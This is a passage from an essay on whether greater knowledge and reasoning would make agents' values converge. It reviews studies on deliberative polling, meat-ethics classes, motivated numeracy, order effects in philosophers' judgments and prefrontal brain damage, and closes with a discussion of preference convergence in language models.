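Ten months later, most of the change had gone. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but rose to 4.01 by the following July, reversing nearly three quarters of the shift. The long-term effect on policy views seems to disappear when participants are compared with the control group, although they stayed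 more politically engaged and voted differently.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve voters, but it matters less for the thought experiment. Fishkin and colleagues point out that memories fade and that people go back to their usual friends and news. An agent that remembered everything it had learned would not forget the briefing on refugees. A more worrying possibility is that participants changed their answers just to fit in. The organizers tried to prevent this by keeping questionnaires confidential and never asking for a show of hands.

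### A class on eating meat

Many political disputes are about means, but whether to eat meat is more plainly a moral question. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group studied the ethics of eating meat, and the other the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and then joined a 50-minute discussion.

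Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, a news item about an early version of the study, reports no sign of a return to meat during the two months of data.

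Jalil and colleagues also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after learning about its ethics. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, then ran a similar study with 730 students, who read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes. Half of them also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Students in this study also ate less meat.

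These studies bear on whether values stay the same as an agent learns more. A little information and argument changed what some students approved of, and some of them acted on their new views when choosing lunch. Like Omar, they may only have needed to learn where suffering was occurring.

The studies don't show which part of the lesson had the effect. The students learned facts about farms, followed an argument and, in some cases, saw distressing pictures. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* covers the first study. Its researchers had different guesses about whether the video's emotional impact or the argument mattered more. If the emotional impact did, Velleman's objection applies, since a student could learn the same facts from a printed page and be less moved.

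A lesson can change people's values without bringing them closer together. Suppose we pick two students at random from the group that studied charity. The chance that one of them agrees that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical and the other doesn't is

2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 41%

In the group that studied meat, it is

2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 49%

The lesson pushed students in one direction but left them more divided, because it persuaded only some of them. If more lessons eventually persuaded 90%, the figure would fall to 18%. But if no lesson could persuade the students this one didn't, the division would be permanent. We can't tell from one class which would happen.

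### Better reasoners and political evidence

If people disagree because they misunderstand the evidence, people who are better at understanding evidence should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's *numeracy*, or skill at reasoning with numbers, and then showed them a table of results. Some people saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

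| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have made things worse, since only 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Someone who looks only at the 223 users who got better could wrongly conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control, which compared crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that hadn't. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the correct answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives.

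When the question was about the skin cream, more numerate people were more likely to get the right answer. When it was about the gun ban, people's answers depended on their politics, and Kahan and colleagues found that this division was greater among the most numerate people. They argue that people use their ability selectively. Numerate people accept the obvious answer if they like it, but if they dislike it, they do the arithmetic and discover that it is wrong. Less numerate people are more likely to accept the obvious answer whether or not they like it.

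The participants were answering a factual question about some numbers rather than a moral one, so the finding bears on the third step of the argument from shared emotions, which says that agents' beliefs will come to agree as they learn more. It suggests that emotions can hinder this agreement. If Omar remains devoted to his fishing club, he may use his improved reasoning to find faults in studies of fish pain, and thinking a thousand times faster would give him time to find many.

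However, the evidence that reasoning ability makes this worse is shaky. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. If they are right, numeracy doesn't make people more biased, but it doesn't follow that it makes them less biased, as someone who expects better reasoners to agree might hope.

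Even the original experiment compared different people and didn't make anyone better with numbers. Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned which table each person saw, but they couldn't randomly assign skill with numbers. People who are good with numbers may also follow politics more closely or care more about it, and would then differ in B and E as well as R.

There is also a limit to this kind of bias. An agent that stops thinking early can misread a table, but an agent that has all the relevant true beliefs has, by definition, read it correctly. Bias is therefore more of a problem for agents that are still learning, as any real agent would be, than for the fully informed agents that philosophers imagine.

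### Professional philosophers

Philosophers spend years thinking about moral arguments, so they are the closest examples we have of people who have already reflected a lot. If reflection removes the effects of chance, the order in which a philosopher hears two cases shouldn't affect her judgment of them.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and people outside universities. For example, people who first consider pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley may then judge diverting the trolley with a switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

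In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers showed these effects because they had answered quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues in question.

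These studies test path dependence more directly than the others, and they suggest that Ines's trouble with the dam isn't just a product of a made-up example. They don't show that order would still matter after a thousand years. A delay during an online questionnaire adds very little reflection, and knowing about order effects might eventually lead a careful thinker to try both orders, as a faster Ines could.

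Philosophers also disagree about the most general questions in ethics. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly a third of respondents accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best results. About as many favored deontology, which holds that duties and rights matter in themselves, and slightly more favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Philosophers have debated these three theories for a long time, and none has majority support.

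Smith's two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, seem to have many real counterparts. But the survey is weaker evidence about values than it seems. A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree about torture, lying and most questions that come up in ordinary life, and disagree mainly about why. Philosophers are also rewarded for original arguments, which may keep disputes going that they would otherwise settle. Nobody matched the philosophers for emotional structure, so some may lean toward deontology because, for example, they feel more strongly about betrayal. A follower of Hume would predict that kind of disagreement.

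### Changed emotions and intact knowledge

The reverse of the thought experiment is to keep knowledge and intelligence the same and change the emotions. Surgery and strokes have occasionally come close to this by damaging the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area at the bottom and middle of the front of the brain. People with this damage can have very little compassion, shame or guilt, although they can still reason and still know the social rules.

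Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six such patients. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but none responded normally to upsetting pictures, and their families described severe losses of empathy and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain. Everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 scenarios. Some involved no moral question, and others ranged from diverting a runaway boxcar to smothering one's own baby to save a group of people.

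The patients answered normally when the question wasn't moral or the harm was fairly impersonal, as when someone diverts the boxcar. They differed from healthy people on 13 difficult scenarios that involved directly harming someone, usually to save others. In those scenarios, the odds that a patient would approve of the harmful act were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If a healthy person had a 50% chance of approving, a patient would have about an 82% chance.

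This supports the idea that emotional structure affects moral judgment even when people have similar knowledge and intelligence. But eight other scenarios also involved directly harming someone, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of looking after it, and every patient rejected all of those acts. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on learned rules. So two people with very different emotions can give the same verdict if they learned the same rule and nothing in the case gives them a reason to break it. It is harder to know whether they both care about the verdict.

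Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, doubted that the scenarios measured what Koenigs and colleagues said they did. They asked five professional philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers judged that only 48% of those involving direct harm were real choices between a utilitarian option and a non-utilitarian one. Koenigs and colleagues then reanalyzed their data using that classification. The patients chose the utilitarian option 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for people with other brain damage. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the three groups were about equally unwilling to do wrong. By then, Ciaramelli and colleagues had also found that the kind of brain damage these patients had selectively affects moral judgment.

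The patients' answers do seem to be different, but it isn't clear that a simple loss of emotion explains the difference. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that such patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Someone who had lost their emotions and cared only about results would presumably take the money. Koenigs and colleagues think that the patients feel too little concern for others but too much anger when provoked. The injury changes E in several ways, and not all of them are reductions.

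The game involves real money, while the moral dilemmas are hypothetical. This matters because a person who calls an act right may not do it. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested what patients would do for someone else. They recruited 25 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whereas most earlier studies had fewer than ten, along with 15 people with other brain damage and 40 healthy people. On each turn, participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle hard for a bigger one. The reward went to them half the time and to a stranger the other half.

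The patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but for the stranger they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than people with other brain damage. This makes it unlikely that they approved of sacrificing one person for five because they cared more about the five. They may have known that five is more than one and felt less horror at sacrificing the one. If so, they endorse the utilitarian answer in roughly the way the second Omar might admit fishing was wrong and keep going every Sunday.

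Lockwood and colleagues also found that damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, while patients with damage further to the side were more willing to help than those with damage elsewhere. Combining both kinds of patient in one small group could easily hide this difference.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients approved of the utilitarian option, harming one person to save several, less often than healthy people and showed stronger bodily signs of emotion while they decided. This fits the idea that strong feelings make people reject that option. But van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral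 amygdala damage*, found that damage to part of the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, impairs utilitarian judgment. This suggests that emotion does not always push people away from utilitarian answers.

Many psychologists once explained such findings by saying that quick emotional reactions produce rule-based answers and slow reasoning produces utilitarian ones. If so, an agent that thought much faster might become more utilitarian, even with the same emotions. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that separates three things the older dilemmas did not: how sensitive people are to consequences, how sensitive they are to moral norms, and how much they prefer doing nothing. It concludes that the older theory is at best incomplete. In the experiments reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons before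 choosing gave more weight to moral norms. So we can't assume that more reasoning would lead everyone to favor the best total outcome.

Koenigs's participants had at most 25 seconds to answer each final question. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could do nearly seven hours of thinking in that time. The study therefore shows how emotional differences affect fairly quick judgments, but not whether a patient and a healthy person would agree after talking for a day.

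### Language models

Researchers can't make a person a thousand times more capable, but they can compare language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) of widely varying ability. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fitted a single utility function, like the elm machine's. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, should also prefer A to C.

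The choices of more capable models fitted such a function better, and their preferences were also more similar to each other. At first sight, this resembles the convergence that Geddes predicted, in which smarter minds see the same moral picture more clearly.

A simpler explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same text, including a large part of the public internet. That text contains human preferences, such as preferring a cured disease to a lost umbrella, and a more capable model may just be better at picking them up. Such models could then agree with each other even where the text is wrong, as two students who memorized the same textbook would.

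A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a language model's preferences are

P = *s*T + √(1 − *s*²)N

where T is the pattern of preferences in the shared text, N is a set of random quirks peculiar to that language model, and *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how well it has absorbed the text. If T and N have the same spread and the quirks of different language models are unrelated, the correlation between the preferences of two of them is *s*₁ × *s*₂. Two weak ones with *s* = 0.3 would have a correlation of only 0.09, while two strong ones with *s* = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81. They would look as if they were converging, though neither had reasoned about values at all.

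The same could happen later in training. Companies teach their models to be helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with crimes, and a more capable model may learn to behave this way more thoroughly. Since the companies want similar things, their most capable models would end up alike. Badger expected much the same of aliens shaped by similar pressures.

Models trained on shared text may still converge through reasoning, but their similarity after training can't establish that they did. A better test would be to train models on text from societies with very different values and see whether the more capable ones still became more alike. Researchers could also stop training a model and give it increasing amounts of time to reason about the same choices. If models that started with different preferences converged as they reasoned longer, shared text would be a poor explanation for the convergence,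 although what each model had learned might still guide it.

Asking a model to choose between two outcomes also has limits. A model that must choose will pick one even if it has no preference. Consistent answers are some evidence of a real preference, but they don't show that the model would act on it, just as a patient's answer to a trolley problem doesn't show how much physical effort he would make for an outcome.

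Developers usually train large and small language models separately, so comparing them can't show whether an agent would endorse the values it held before it improved. It also isn't clear that language models have emotional structures, let alone the same one. If they don't, agreement between them can't show what shared emotions would produce.

### From small gains to vast ones

America in One Room narrowed disagreement under favorable conditions. The voters had mostly heard one side before, they had to listen to the other, and many of their disputes were about what a policy would do. The lesson on meat shows that people can become more divided for a while after learning the same things. Kahan and colleagues' result, if it holds up, shows that people who care about being on the right side can misuse better reasoning.

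None of these researchers checked whether the remaining disagreement was about facts. After their weekend, Democrats and Republicans were still 2.33 points apart on refugees, down from 3.75, and that result is consistent with two explanations. They may still have had different beliefs about how refugees affect wages or crime, in which case more information might narrow the gap again. If every weekend shrank it by the same proportion, five weekends in total would reduce it to about 0.35. Or the first weekend may have cleared up all the factual misunderstandings, and the voters who still disagreed cared about different things. Then the gap would stay at 2.33 however much they learned.

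Researchers could test this with pairs of people who score alike on sympathy for animals but disagree about fishing. They could give both people the same information and ask them at each stage what they believe about fish and what they think of anglers. If these pairs came to agree much more often than pairs with different scores, that would support the four-step argument. If many of them agreed about the fish but still disagreed about the anglers, that would count against the first step.

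Even that experiment would add far less knowledge than the thought experiment imagines. Differences between people in numeracy or education are also small by comparison, and a trend within the human range may not continue beyond it. People who use their intelligence to defend their side might stop if they were intelligent enough to see through their own excuses.

A philosopher's career is probably the longest period of reflection we can observe. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could do as much thinking in about 15 days as a philosopher does in 40 years. The disagreements in the PhilPapers survey are therefore evidence about roughly the first two weeks of such a mind's reflection. The evidence is imperfect even for those two weeks, because a philosopher's emotions change over 40 years as she falls in love, loses her parents and grows old.
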